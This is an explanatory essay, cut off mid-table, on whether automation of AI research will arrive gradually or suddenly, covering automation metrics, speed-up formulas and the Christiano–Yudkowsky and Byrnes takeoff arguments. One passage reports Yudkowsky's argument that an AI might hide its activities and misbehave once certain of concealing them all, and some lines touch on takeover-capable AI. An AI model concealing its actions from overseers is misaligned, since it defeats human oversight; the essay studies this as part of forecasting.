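# Will AI research be automated suddenly or by degrees, and how fast does AI progress go in between?

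## What zero, partial and full automation of AI research mean

AI research, or AI research and development (AI R&D), is the work that improves AI systems through software: finding ideas, collecting data, writing code, running experiments and large training runs, and judging the results. For most of the field's history, people did nearly all of it. The companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI and Anthropic, now hand a growing part of it to the systems themselves, and OpenAI has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) traces today's debate back to the computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would bring on an "intelligence explosion". The report summarizes a July 2025 workshop for AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts, run by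 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute in Washington.

Many levels lie between people doing all of this work and AI doing all of it. If AI went from doing little to doing everything in one step, nobody would get a warning, because nothing would look unusual the month before. Intermediate levels give warning, but they also bring full automation sooner, since AI that does half the research already speeds up the development of the next AI. For this reason, according to Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), an intelligence explosion could start well before full automation. The warning also helps only those who can see it. Toner and colleagues describe a possible "strategic surprise" in which research speeds up enormously in secret inside a company, and outsiders notice little until the resulting systems are deployed.

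### The work, task by task

A typical AI research project might start with a language model that keeps making mistakes in long calculations. A researcher suspects that its training data contain too few worked solutions, and she has to decide whether testing this idea is a better use of staff time and computer chips than testing a dozen others. She designs a test that compares two small models, identical except for their training data. A colleague writes the code that assembles the data and trains the models. Someone launches the runs, notices overnight that one has crashed, finds the fault and restarts it. When the results come in, a person has to judge whether a small gain is real, whether it would hold in a far larger model, and what to try next.

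Toner and colleagues divide AI research roughly between research scientists, who choose hypotheses, design experiments and interpret unexpected results, and research engineers, who write code, monitor runs and fix bugs. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, lists more than sixty tasks in six groups (deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating). Its staff split a task further wherever AI might plausibly take over the parts at very different times.

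"Half automated" could describe very different companies. In one, AI writes all the code and monitors all the experiments, while people choose every question and judge every answer. Human judgement is then a bottleneck task, meaning one that AI cannot yet do and that limits the overall pace of research however fast the other tasks become. In another, AI does half of the projects from start to finish and people do the other half, so the company can keep adding AI projects until it runs out of chips.

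Partial automation may also mean that AI helps with nearly everything while a person supervises. Epoch AI's scale is designed for this case and rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) through 3 (AI does large chunks under close direction) and 4 (AI does most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises) to 5 (AI needs little or no human involvement). How much research counts as automated depends heavily on which level is the threshold. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic, using this scale, put more than 90% of its AI research at level 3 or above, 26% at level 4 and none at level 5.

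AI research is already partly automated. Compilers took over translating programs into machine instructions decades ago, and researchers have long used search programs to tune the settings of their training runs. Toner and colleagues report that some observers see today's AI tools as a continuation of this trend, comparable to the move from machine code to modern programming languages. The zero point of any automation scale is therefore a convention, and to be useful it should be defined by the tasks that people still did at a stated date.

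Full automation is the point at which AI does every AI research task at least as well as people and the work needs no human labour. A company whose research is fully automated may still need people to raise money, rent buildings and keep data centres running. Designing and making chips is also separate from AI research, although Toner and colleagues count some hardware work as AI R&D.

### Four scores for one workplace

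The automation share is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI does in place of people, with each task weighted by the human time or cost it would otherwise take. The choice of weight can change the share severalfold. In a made-up example, a team of ten works 400 hours a week, and AI takes over all of its routine coding and nothing else.

| Work before AI | Tasks | Hours | Cost of labour | Lines of code |
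|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine coding | 60 | 160 | $16,000 | 9,000 |
| Running and debugging | 20 | 80 | $8,000 | 1,000 |
| Choosing questions, designing, judging | 20 | 160 | $40,000 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 400 | $64,000 | 10,000 |
| **Share that AI now does** | **60%** | **40%** | **25%** | **90%** |

This company could truthfully announce that AI writes 90% of its code. By cost, AI has taken over a quarter of the work.

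Code is the easiest of the four to count but probably the worst guide. AI may write more lines for the same function, and when code takes little effort to produce, people may request things they would never have written by hand. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR (a nonprofit that tests AI models) writing in his own name, gives an example of his own, a tool that draws the dependencies between all the tasks in a project. He considers it possible that AI speeds up writing such low-stakes code more than twentyfold, while the code is worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code.

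Measuring the automated share of work in hours requires estimating how long each task would have taken a person. The team's time sheets don't show this. Once AI has taken over the coding, they show no coding at all, and a share calculated from them would be zero. There is no good estimate for work that no one would have paid a person to do, and counting it at full human time inflates the share.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several indirect measures of automation, because outsiders cannot observe each task inside a company. These include the capital share, which is the part of research spending that goes on computing power instead of people, the number of researchers, and how they divide their time. Another is how the company divides its computing power between activities, since AI workers use the company's own chips. All of these can change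 for reasons other than automation. A company that buys more chips for bigger experiments raises its capital share without automating anything, and one whose researchers become more productive may well hire more of them. Headcount may also react late. Toner and colleagues note that a company can sideline its staff before its hiring changes. Chan and colleagues accept that no single measure tracks automation perfectly and want companies to report several together.

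### From what AI could do to how fast research goes

A task is automatable when AI could do it and automated when AI does it, and the gap between the two can be wide. Tom Davidson, in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, counts AI as able to "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from rearranging their work around it and could finish doing so within a year if they made it a priority. He distinguishes this from automating the task. If one copy of a model debugs as well as an engineer, AI can perform debugging, but to automate it a company must be able to run enough copies to replace every engineer who debugs. The company must also put those copies to work, which takes trust and new habits as well as chips.

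How much faster research goes also depends on more than the automation share. The economist Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models this speed-up using the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive AI is at those tasks, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. In the invented team above, AI that codes instantly and needs no checking frees 160 of 400 hours, so the same ten people do the old week's work in 240. AI therefore raises the research staff's output by a factor of about 1.7, which is the labour speed-up.

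The progress speed-up is the factor by which AI capabilities improve faster than they would without AI help, and it is usually smaller. The common unit of progress is effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines growth in effective compute in practical terms, as the factor by which one would have had to scale up the computing power used to train an older model, with the algorithms of its day, to match a newer one. Training a model with twice the computing power, on algorithms that need half as much for the same result, increases effective compute fourfold. If effective compute grows as much in six months as it would have grown in a year without AI help, the progress speed-up is 2.

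In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, Ryan Greenblatt, who writes on risks from advanced AI, shows why a labour speed-up produces a smaller speed-up in AI progress. He defines a labour speed-up of 3 as help worth as much to an AI company as having its employees work three times faster. He assumes that two fifths of AI progress comes from software and that the other three fifths continues at its old speed. Tripling the labour would triple the speed of software progress if researchers never had to wait for computing power. Because they do wait, he takes a quarter off the gain, which leaves software progress 2.5 times as fast. Overall progress is then 1.6 times as fast (two fifths of 2.5 plus three fifths of 1). For a labour speed-up of 10, he guesses a progress speed-up of about 3.2. He says these are rough guesses, and the discount for waiting is the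 least certain number in them.

Kwa's estimate for Anthropic starts from the company's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to fill half of a researcher's time and the other half has not sped up, a standard economic formula gives a labour speed-up of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa then raises that to the power 0.55, a rule he takes from Greenblatt, to allow for the part that computing power plays, and gets about 1.8. The figures 8, 2.8 and 1.8 all describe the same company in the same months. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff at Anthropic guessed in October 2026 that AI let them work up to 12 times faster, while METR put the acceleration of the company's progress at about 1.9.

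### When the transition starts and ends

The transition period is the time between a stated low automation share and a stated high one. It has no natural start or end, so anyone who says it will be short or long has to specify both.

Davidson measures from the moment when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to the moment when it could readily automate 100%, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. He calls the starting point fairly arbitrary, but chose it because AI might reach 5% through a few isolated successes such as self-driving cars, and by 50% might already be transforming the economy. He applies the same span to the economy at large and, separately, to research on software and hardware, where his simulations gave a median of 4.3 years. Fixing the weights at 2020 values avoids a problem with using current spending. Once AI does a task cheaply, people spend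 a smaller part of their money on it, so the measured share of automated tasks would shrink just because the automation had worked. But a fixed list of tasks becomes outdated, and AI could do everything on the 2020 list while people worked on research tasks that nobody had thought of then.

The other published test, from Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), uses elasticities instead of a list of tasks. It compares the percentage by which the pace of progress would rise if a company added 1% more human researchers with the percentage if it added 1% more AI workers. The transition begins when the figure for AI first exceeds a tenth of the figure for human labour and ends when it exceeds nine tenths. For example, if 1% more human researchers would raise the pace by 0.5%, the transition begins when 1% more AI workers would raise it by more than 0.05%.

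Forethought's definition covers a different part of the transition from Davidson's, so a forecast of "two years" under one can't be compared with "two years" under the other. In the simplest economic model, where each side's elasticity is proportional to the share of tasks it does, AI has a tenth of the human effect when it does about 9% of the tasks and nine tenths of it at about 47%. On the literal wording, Forethought's transition therefore ends with people still doing about half the tasks. If AI is compared instead with the effect that human labour had before any automation, the span becomes 10% to 90%. An advantage of Forethought's test is that it accounts for bottlenecks. A company with more code than it can use gains almost nothing from another thousand AI programmers, however high its automation share. But no company publishes these elasticities, and measuring them would mean varying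 the number of AI workers and observing the effect on progress.

### Sudden automation and fast progress

How abruptly automation arrives and how fast AI then improves are separate questions, and any combination of answers is possible in principle. According to Forethought, the transition could take anywhere from months to decades, and the pace of AI progress could rise anywhere from twofold to a hundredfold over that period.

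| | Progress speeds up modestly | Progress speeds up enormously |
|---|---|---|
| **Automation by degrees** | AI takes over task after task, but the tasks left to people, or a shortage of further gains, hold back the whole | Every task that AI takes over helps it take over the next, and research races ahead while people still do part of it |
| **Automation in one step** | One new model can replace all the researchers, but experiments still queue for chips and training runs still take months | One new model replaces all the researchers, and the company runs vast numbers of copies of it |

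Most of the futures that Toner and colleagues' workshop discussed belong in the top row. In the "explosion" version, AI first raises research productivity by perhaps 20%, then multiplies it by 10, 100 and 1,000 as its share of the work grows. A software feedback loop drives this growth, as better AI does more and better AI research, which produces better AI without needing more chips. In the "fizzle" version, AI's share of the work also rises, but the acceleration fades because each further improvement takes more effort than the last one supplied. The difference between the two depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times the quality of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, a fully automated loop accelerates.

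In the workshop's other two cases, people still do some of the research. In one, AI can't do some tasks, and these limit how fast everything else can go. Participants named this case after Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about the slowest part of a system. In the other, the "expanding pie", research keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, but progress may still be very rapid.

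The bottom row depends on what a company could do with a sudden increase in researchers. Forethought, writing in early 2025, counted a few hundred people working on software research at a leading company and thought full automation could raise this to the equivalent of millions. But the estimates it cites for the initial speed-up in software range only from 2 to 20 times, and it calls them very speculative. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and a million researchers would have to share the same chips to test their ideas.

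The rows and columns affect each other, as Davidson's method shows. He first estimates how much extra effective compute separates 20% automation from 100%, and then how fast AI developers will cross that gap. Partial automation speeds them up. If progress averages five times the old pace, a gap that would have taken ten years to cross takes two, so AI research can pass through many intermediate levels of automation in a short time.

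## Arguments for and against a jump to full automation

People who study the risks of AI were arguing about a jump to full automation years before AI did any noticeable part of AI research. They usually call the two positions "slow takeoff" and "fast takeoff", though a "slow" takeoff can still be very quick. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, contrasts them. In a slow takeoff, early AI such as Codex, a model that writes code, speeds up AI research a little, later models speed it up more, and near-human AI eventually does the vast majority of the work. In a fast takeoff, a single key insight might take AI from far below human level to human level or beyond, with no gradual progress in between.

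The best-known case for intermediate levels is *Takeoff speeds*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), commented on it passage by passage, and MIRI (2021) published his comments with a conversation between the two men. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the dispute is mostly about the world economy. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on Astral Codex Ten, world output now doubles about every 25 years, and Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three. The two men's arguments also apply to AI research, though not with the same strength, because a company can use AI in its own research far more easily than the whole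 economy can absorb it.

### A slightly worse system comes first

Christiano relies on two premises. The first is that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will have a slightly worse AI before anybody has an extremely capable one. The second is that the slightly worse AI will already be worth almost as much. On these premises, AI would be able to do half of a researcher's job before it could do nine tenths, and nine tenths before it could do all of it. Companies would use each of these AIs as soon as they had it.

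The pursuit of profit should prevent any large jump in AI capability. In a passage that Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss, Christiano supposes that a group can raise some sum of money to train an AI that could take over the world. He argues that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been profitable for somebody to raise half that sum and train an AI that could merely transform the world, because they would have earned absurd profits in those six months. In a crowded and well-funded field, few opportunities that large should last long.

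Yudkowsky accepts the first premise and rejects the second. He argues that a system may contain 19 of the 20 insights its successor needs without having 95% of the successor's ability, and that 95% of the ability may bring far less than 95% of the effect. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, added little to earlier AI techniques by his count, yet it broke the trend in computer Go performance. The prototypes that preceded the Wright brothers' first aeroplane weren't machines that flew 80% slower. Similarly, no cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas was handling a tenth of its transactions a year before Bitcoin appeared.

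Yudkowsky's most important example is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. He argues that chimpanzees have at least 95% of what makes a human brain work, but nowhere near 10% of the human effect on the world. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful. A quantity that nobody is trying to improve can change very suddenly, but AI developers do try to make AI useful, so its usefulness should grow more smoothly. Yudkowsky replies that a small number of genetic changes turned an animal that was good at chimpanzee problems into one that could eventually build a nuclear power plant. He concludes that some small changes in design must bring many abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for.

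The Bitcoin example is weaker evidence than the chimpanzee one because users crowd onto the leading network. A nearly identical currency might attract almost nobody, so its share of transactions would be a poor measure of its quality. But a company that uses AI in its own research gains from a model that can do half the debugging, whether or not a rival has a better one. Yudkowsky also relies heavily on regulation and slow institutions, pointing out that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little when approval takes up the rest of the time. But an AI company doesn't need anyone's approval to let a model run its experiments. Most of his reasons for doubting that ability translates into practical effect are therefore weaker inside an AI company, though his doubt about whether nearly all the right ingredients give nearly all the ability still applies in full.

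For language models, events since 2021 favour Christiano. Models that fall well short of a full researcher already do large chunks of the work in most of Anthropic's AI research. But Yudkowsky never ruled out useful early systems. He accepted that a company might sell superhuman translation for six months before much more capable AI arrived, and thought this would not change the eventual outcome.

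### One missing ability or many

Research tasks differ in what makes them hard for AI, which is a separate reason to expect intermediate levels of automation. Fixing broken code takes minutes, running the code shows at once whether the fix worked, and the internet holds millions of examples. Choosing which of a dozen ideas to include in the next big training run is much harder to learn, because the result may take months to arrive, few people have made such a choice, and fewer wrote down their reasons. Forethought expects automation to be more gradual where tasks are more varied, where someone still has to collect the data, and where long tasks make data slow to accumulate.

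By the same reasoning, AI research should automate more suddenly than most work. Forethought argues that AI software research involves a narrower range of tasks than chip design or chip production, that people do all of it on computers, and that there is plenty of data online and in the heads of AI companies' employees.

Tasks that look very different may also depend on the same missing ability, such as learning on the job. A new researcher is of limited use in her first week, but after six months she knows which measurements to distrust, whose code tends to break, and which ideas the team tried last year and dropped. Even a very capable AI lacks much of this knowledge if it starts every project with only its training and a file of notes. In a hypothetical company with 100 equally large research tasks, such knowledge matters little for 60 of them and is essential for the other 40. The automated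 share climbs to 60% as models improve, then stalls until a model can learn the way a new employee does, when it jumps to 100% almost at once. During the stall, nobody could tell from the share alone whether automating the last 40 tasks would take a month or a decade.

The share jumps like this only if the missing ability arrives nearly complete. A first version that gets muddled after a week's experience will take over the tasks that need a week's experience and leave those that need a year's. Companies can also use better notes and searchable records of old experiments to let AI do some of the 40 tasks before the ability arrives. The jump to full automation also requires that no other ability be missing. If 15 of the 40 tasks also require a sense of which surprising results are worth pursuing, learning on the job would raise the share only to 85%, which is still a large jump.

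So the number of separate abilities AI lacks matters more than the number of tasks it can't yet do. Nobody has a good way to count these abilities in advance, because people mostly find out what a task requires by watching AI fail at it. The past offers some support to both sides. Yudkowsky notes that many things seemed to start working at the same time between GPT-2 and GPT-3, two successive language models from OpenAI. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) attributes the broad gains of 2019–2023 to training on ever more of the internet, which improved AI at many things that nobody had aimed for. Since then, developers have gone back to training for chosen skills with carefully selected data and practice environments. The essay predicts fewer such broad gains from now on, because the remaining abilities are more specialised and less related to each other.

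### From 99% to 99.9%

AI can also go from usually failing at a long task to usually succeeding without gaining any new ability. Suppose a task has 100 steps that all have to go right. If AI gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the task 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it completes the task 90% of the time.

| Success at each step | Task of 10 steps | Task of 100 steps | Task of 1,000 steps |
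|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

On a test of single steps, a rise in AI's success rate from 99% to 99.9% would look negligible. But a company that needs the whole 100-step task would see AI go from succeeding just over one time in three to nine times in ten, and might well hand the task over.

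Research contains tasks of every length, from a one-line fix to a project of several months. An AI that gets 99% of steps right is dependable on tasks of 10 steps, unreliable on tasks of 100 and useless on tasks of 1,000. Cutting its error rate to a tenth makes it as dependable on tasks ten times as long as it was on the shorter ones. If reliability rises steadily, AI takes over the short tasks first and the long ones later, so the share of research that is automated rises gradually. That share jumps only if a large part of the work consists of tasks of about the same length, or if reliability itself jumps.

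A steady rise also takes time. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, gives a rule of thumb that each extra "nine" of reliability, such as the step from 99% to 99.9%, takes ten times as much computing power. It also cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that better algorithms make the same computing power go about four times as far each year. At that rate, better algorithms alone would supply the tenfold increase in about 20 months. New chips and help from AI would both shorten this. If AI tripled the pace, the increase would take less than seven months.

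Reliability could jump if AI got better at catching its own mistakes. Human researchers make errors all day, and most do no harm because somebody notices them. If an AI that gets 99% of steps right starts to notice and repair nine out of ten of its mistakes, only one step in a thousand still goes wrong. It gains a nine of reliability on tasks of every length, perhaps without ten times the computing power. This is a version of the missing-ability argument, with self-correction as the missing ability.

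Human checking can end abruptly even if AI reliability improves gradually. Suppose a task takes a researcher eight hours. AI now makes a first attempt at almost no cost, and she spends an hour checking it, then does the task herself if the attempt is wrong. When AI succeeds 90% of the time, she spends an average of 1.8 hours per task (one hour plus a tenth of eight). At 99% she spends 1.08 hours, and at 99.9% about 1.01. As long as she checks every attempt, she spends at least one hour per task, however reliable the AI gets. Her time drops to zero when the company decides to stop checking.

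The move to full automation is the step from level 4 to level 5 on Epoch AI's scale, and Anthropic has not yet taken it for any of its research. Companies can take it gradually, by checking one attempt in five instead of all of them, and by ending checks first on work where a mistake would do little harm.

### Each round of improvement takes time

An AI model can't help build its successor until it has been built itself, which takes time. For software, the main delay is training, which takes about three months for a leading model. Forethought points out that post-training, the further training that shapes a finished model for particular kinds of work, takes much less time. If getting from 20% automation to full automation takes five rounds, with each model helping to build the next, it will take at least 15 months at three months a round. It would take ten weeks if two weeks of post-training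 were enough for each round.

If full automation takes several rounds, delays of this kind rule out an overnight transition. But they don't limit how much AI can improve in one round. If a single training run produced a model that could do all the research tasks its predecessors couldn't, the three-month delay would come before the jump and wouldn't make it more gradual.

Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replies that the gap between them could be days, and compares self-improvement to the chain reaction in a nuclear pile, an early form of reactor. In a pile, a 0.2% difference in the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces can decide whether the reaction dies out or explodes. At an average of 0.999, a thousand neutrons fall to about 370 after a thousand generations and to practically none after ten thousand. At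 1.001, they grow to about 2,700 and then about 22 million. Yudkowsky adds that the first working pile had an almost critical forerunner one hour earlier.

Yudkowsky is right that a smooth change in one quantity can produce a violent change in another, but a nuclear pile also gives warning before it goes critical. When a steady source feeds neutrons into a subcritical pile, each one leads to a total of about 10 neutrons if the multiplication number is 0.9, about 100 if it is 0.99 and about 1,000 if it is 0.999, so anyone with a neutron counter can see the critical point coming. A company whose models do more and more of its research would similarly notice its research getting faster before the feedback loop could sustain itself. How long the warning lasts depends on how quickly the multiplication number rises, which the analogy can't be used to estimate. The analogy is a better argument for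 a sudden change in the pace of progress than for a sudden switch from human to AI researchers.

### A new kind of AI

Steve Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, makes the fullest recent case for a jump in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He doesn't think language models will ever be able to, for example, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. He expects researchers to eventually find a different kind of AI that learns the way the human brain does.

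Byrnes bases his argument on the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm made of about 100 million repeating units. The design of the whole brain has to fit into a rather small genome, and not much evolution happened between chimpanzees and people. Yet with the same brain design, people went on to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which had anything to do with life on the savannah. Byrnes concludes that there is a fairly simple core of intelligence that language models lack. An AI that had it could take up AI research as a person does, by figuring out whatever it didn't know.

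Language models imitate human text, which makes them useful early but, in Byrnes's view, naturally limits them to what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to learn from nothing, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Byrnes argues that getting a program like AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level takes very little more. Any obstacle that could keep a brain-like AI from superintelligence would probably also keep it from using language or doing serious intellectual work. Its early versions would attract little attention or money until they could do something that language models can't, so the approach would seem unimpressive until late in its development.

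Byrnes guesses that it would take 0 to 30 person-years of research, over at most two calendar years, to get the new AI from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent. He finds millions of person-years for the same gap in AI 2027, a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress. He also thinks that training might take no more than one gaming graphics card, so the developers would feel little pressure to sell early versions to pay for chips.

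Byrnes's jump doesn't require AI to improve itself. He uses a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the rate at which intelligence grows equals the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. In AI 2027, improvement gets steadily harder, but progress is fast because automated researchers increase the effort even faster. In Byrnes's scenario, a few people with the right idea make fast progress because the remaining work is easy. By the time their AI is good at AI research, it is good at everything else too, and the critical period has already passed. The share of AI research that is automated could rise gradually for years as language models take over more tasks, level off short of 100%, and then jump to 100%.

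An obvious objection is that if something so powerful and so cheap existed, somebody would have found it by now. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs with enormous profit potential are rare (a later section examines whether the history of other technologies supports this). But large rewards don't always lead to quick discoveries. People put wheels on suitcases surprisingly late, and nobody has yet proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, despite a million-dollar prize.

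Early versions of the new AI might also be more useful than Byrnes expects. Developers could train it partly on human text or attach it to a language model, and either would make it worth using before it was finished. Companies with huge amounts of computing power could also get an inefficient version to work before anyone had an efficient one. Byrnes responds that progress would be gradual only if some obstacle let the AI do impressive things but kept it short of superintelligence during hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one.

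That is a reasonable challenge, but it proves less than he wants, because engineers often discover an obstacle only when they run into it. Language models also have a fairly simple core. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), another essay from Astral Codex Ten, dates the transformer, the design they are built on, to 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback to 2022, and models that reason at length before answering to 2024. Seven years of work and many useful products came between the transformer and the reasoning models. In a note from July 2026, Byrnes argues that language models needed this long series of improvements because of the way they depend on data and computing power, and that brain-like AI wouldn't need it. He may be right, but nobody has yet built a brain-like AI that could confirm it.

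AI agents might also discover the new kind of AI themselves. Byrnes doubts this and expects language models to remain a helpful tool, like a programming library. He also says he isn't sure he would care, since his concern is what happens afterwards. But it matters a lot for the automation of AI research, because if AI did most of the work that led to its own replacement, research would already have been largely automated before the jump.

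The dispute is about whether an AI that can't yet replace researchers can still do a good part of their work. Christiano's argument requires this to stay true until full automation. It is already true of language models, but Byrnes can accept that and still expect a jump, as long as language models stall before full automation and whatever replaces them is useless until it is almost finished. He declines to argue for the stall in his post and says the world will probably find out quite soon. If language models instead keep taking over tasks until none are left, the kind of AI he expects will arrive too late to cause a jump.

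### Using a model early or holding it back

The pace of automation depends on when companies use AI as well as on what it can do, and they have every reason to use it early in their own research. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* argues that everyone serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate AI research, and that other jobs matter to them mainly as a source of money and staff. This pressure should make progress steadier. If there were an easy way to speed up the researchers, somebody would already be using it, so whatever still slows automation is probably a real obstacle. In a job that nobody has tried to automate, by contrast, easy gains can build up for years before a company pursues them. The essay leaves open whether the automation of AI research will be smooth throughout.

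A company could nevertheless finish a very capable model and hold it back for fear that it would leak or misbehave. Byrnes adds that an engineer's time might be better spent improving the current model than putting it to work, and he doubts that the developers of a brain-like AI would get beyond testing before it became superintelligent. Yudkowsky suggests that the AI itself might hide what it is doing. He argues that an AI would behave well if it expected to conceal only 95% of its activities, but could misbehave once it was certain of concealing all of them. Its behaviour would then change suddenly, although its skill at concealment had grown smoothly.

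Suppose a company's current models do 40% of its research, and in January it finishes a model that could do 80%. It tests the new model for five months, then switches everything over in the first week of June. The share of research that is automated doubles within that week, although the share that could be automated had already doubled in January. But if the new model would have doubled the pace of progress, the company gives up five months' worth of progress at the old pace by waiting. A company with a rival close behind will be reluctant to give up that much, though one with a long lead, or with serious doubts about the model's safety, might do so.

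Even if automation rises gradually, the last part of the hand-over could be quick. Once AI can do 99% of AI research and the company already uses it for most of that work, the chips and software are in place. Handing over the remaining tasks might take days, because it requires no recruitment, robots or licence. Businesses normally change far more slowly because of contracts, employment law and staff, but a research group inside an AI company probably faces fewer of these obstacles than almost any other workplace. Such a quick hand-over would not be a jump from low automation to high, because a long rise would have come before it. It could still speed up research by much more than 1% if the tasks people had kept were holding up the rest.

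### Gradual inside, sudden outside

People inside and outside an AI company could watch the same transition and disagree about whether it was sudden. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes the automation of AI research as unlikely to happen in one recognisable event, and as taking place almost entirely out of public view. If a company's automation share rose by five percentage points a month, from 30% to 90% within a year, its staff would notice little change from one month to the next, while an outsider who saw only the first and last figures would see the share triple. Model releases have the same effect. A company may improve its internal model every few weeks but release one to the public only twice a year, so the public gets half a year of improvement at once.

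How much AI progress people notice also depends on their jobs. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* suggests that in 2025, people noticed more progress the more closely their work resembled an AI researcher's. Programmers noticed a lot because AI companies had concentrated on coding, while most other people noticed much less. Once AI research is automated, companies will find it worthwhile to automate other work quickly, so a teacher or a novelist would experience a more abrupt change than a researcher. The essay predicts a year or two in which public models do far worse than they could at tasks unrelated to AI research, because the most talented people are working on something else.

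Economic statistics could mislead in the same way. Yudkowsky expects world output to keep growing at an ordinary rate until a superintelligence acts, because regulation and habit will keep earlier AI out of most of the economy. If so, output would jump even if AI research had passed through every level of automation. Christiano's test, which is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles over one year, would then indicate a fast takeoff however gradually AI companies had automated their research.

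The public may also miss a real acceleration at first. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* compares the public to a bystander who sees a car go past at 200 miles an hour and, a few minutes later, another at 300. The bystander may hardly notice the difference, though it is enormous for anyone in the car. Most people already can't keep up with AI progress, so they might miss even a large speed-up, and commentators might decide that automated research had achieved nothing. The bystander would notice a car that flew, however. If automated research eventually produces something that different, outsiders may see it as a jump, even if people who had been at the company throughout could trace it back month by month.

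## How much faster research goes at each level of automation

The last few tasks that people hand over can speed up research more than all the earlier ones together. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours of human work, and AI does a share f of that work instantly. If people move to the remaining tasks, they spend 100 × (1 − f) hours on each project, so the same staff finish 1/(1 − f) times as many projects. That number is the labour speed-up. In the earlier example of an invented team of ten, AI took over the coding, so f was 40% and the speed-up was 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

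In practice AI takes some time to do its share of the work, and people take time to check it. Amdahl's law accounts for this. If AI does a share f of the work s times faster than people did, the labour speed-up is 1/((1 − f) + f/s). With f at 50% and s at 10, the human half of a 100-hour project still takes 50 hours and the AI half takes 5, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. With f at 90%, the human part takes 10 hours and the AI part takes 9, so the speed-up is about 5.3. The essay *AI's most important number has never been measured* traces the law to a four-page paper from 1967 about parallel processors.

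| Share that AI does (f) | Labour speed-up if AI takes no time | Labour speed-up if AI is 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 5 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 |
| 95% | 20 | 6.9 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 |

If AI takes no time, halving the remaining human work doubles the speed of research, so going from 90% to 95% automation doubles output, just as going from nothing to 50% does. If AI is 10 times faster than people, the speed-up can never exceed 10. Time spent checking the AI's work can alone impose such a limit. The researcher in the earlier example spends an hour checking each eight-hour task, so s can't be higher than 8, and automating 90% of her work makes her at most 4.7 times as productive.

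The formula also assumes that all staff can do the work that is left. An engineer who has spent years writing training code may be bad at choosing research questions. If only half the staff can do the last 10%, the labour speed-up is 5 instead of 10. At 100% automation the formula gives no finite answer, because the work no longer needs human hours. The pace then depends on how many AI workers the company can run and how many experiments its chips can handle.

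### When one task can stand in for another

The calculation so far assumes that every project needs a fixed amount of coding, debugging and judgement, and that extra coding can't make up for missing judgement. In practice, teams can substitute one for another to some extent. If code costs nothing, a researcher can test all twelve of her ideas on small models instead of thinking hard about which one to test. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution (σ), the percentage by which the mix of two inputs shifts when their relative price changes by 1%. It is zero if the inputs can't replace each other at all, as assumed so far, and infinite if they can replace each other completely.

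Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies this idea to AI research with a constant-elasticity production function, a standard formula for combining inputs. If L is the human research staff and X is the AI workforce, counted in human equivalents, research output is

[f^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−f)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The formula holds when σ is between 0 and 1 and f is no higher than X/(L+X). Above that level, there are too few AI workers for all the tasks they could do, so people go back to some of those tasks and output is L + X. The table applies the formula to a company whose AI workforce is 100 times its human staff. The last column shows what would happen if any task could replace any other.

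| Share that AI can do | Fixed recipe (σ = 0) | Some substitution (σ = 0.61) | Perfect substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.8 | 101 |
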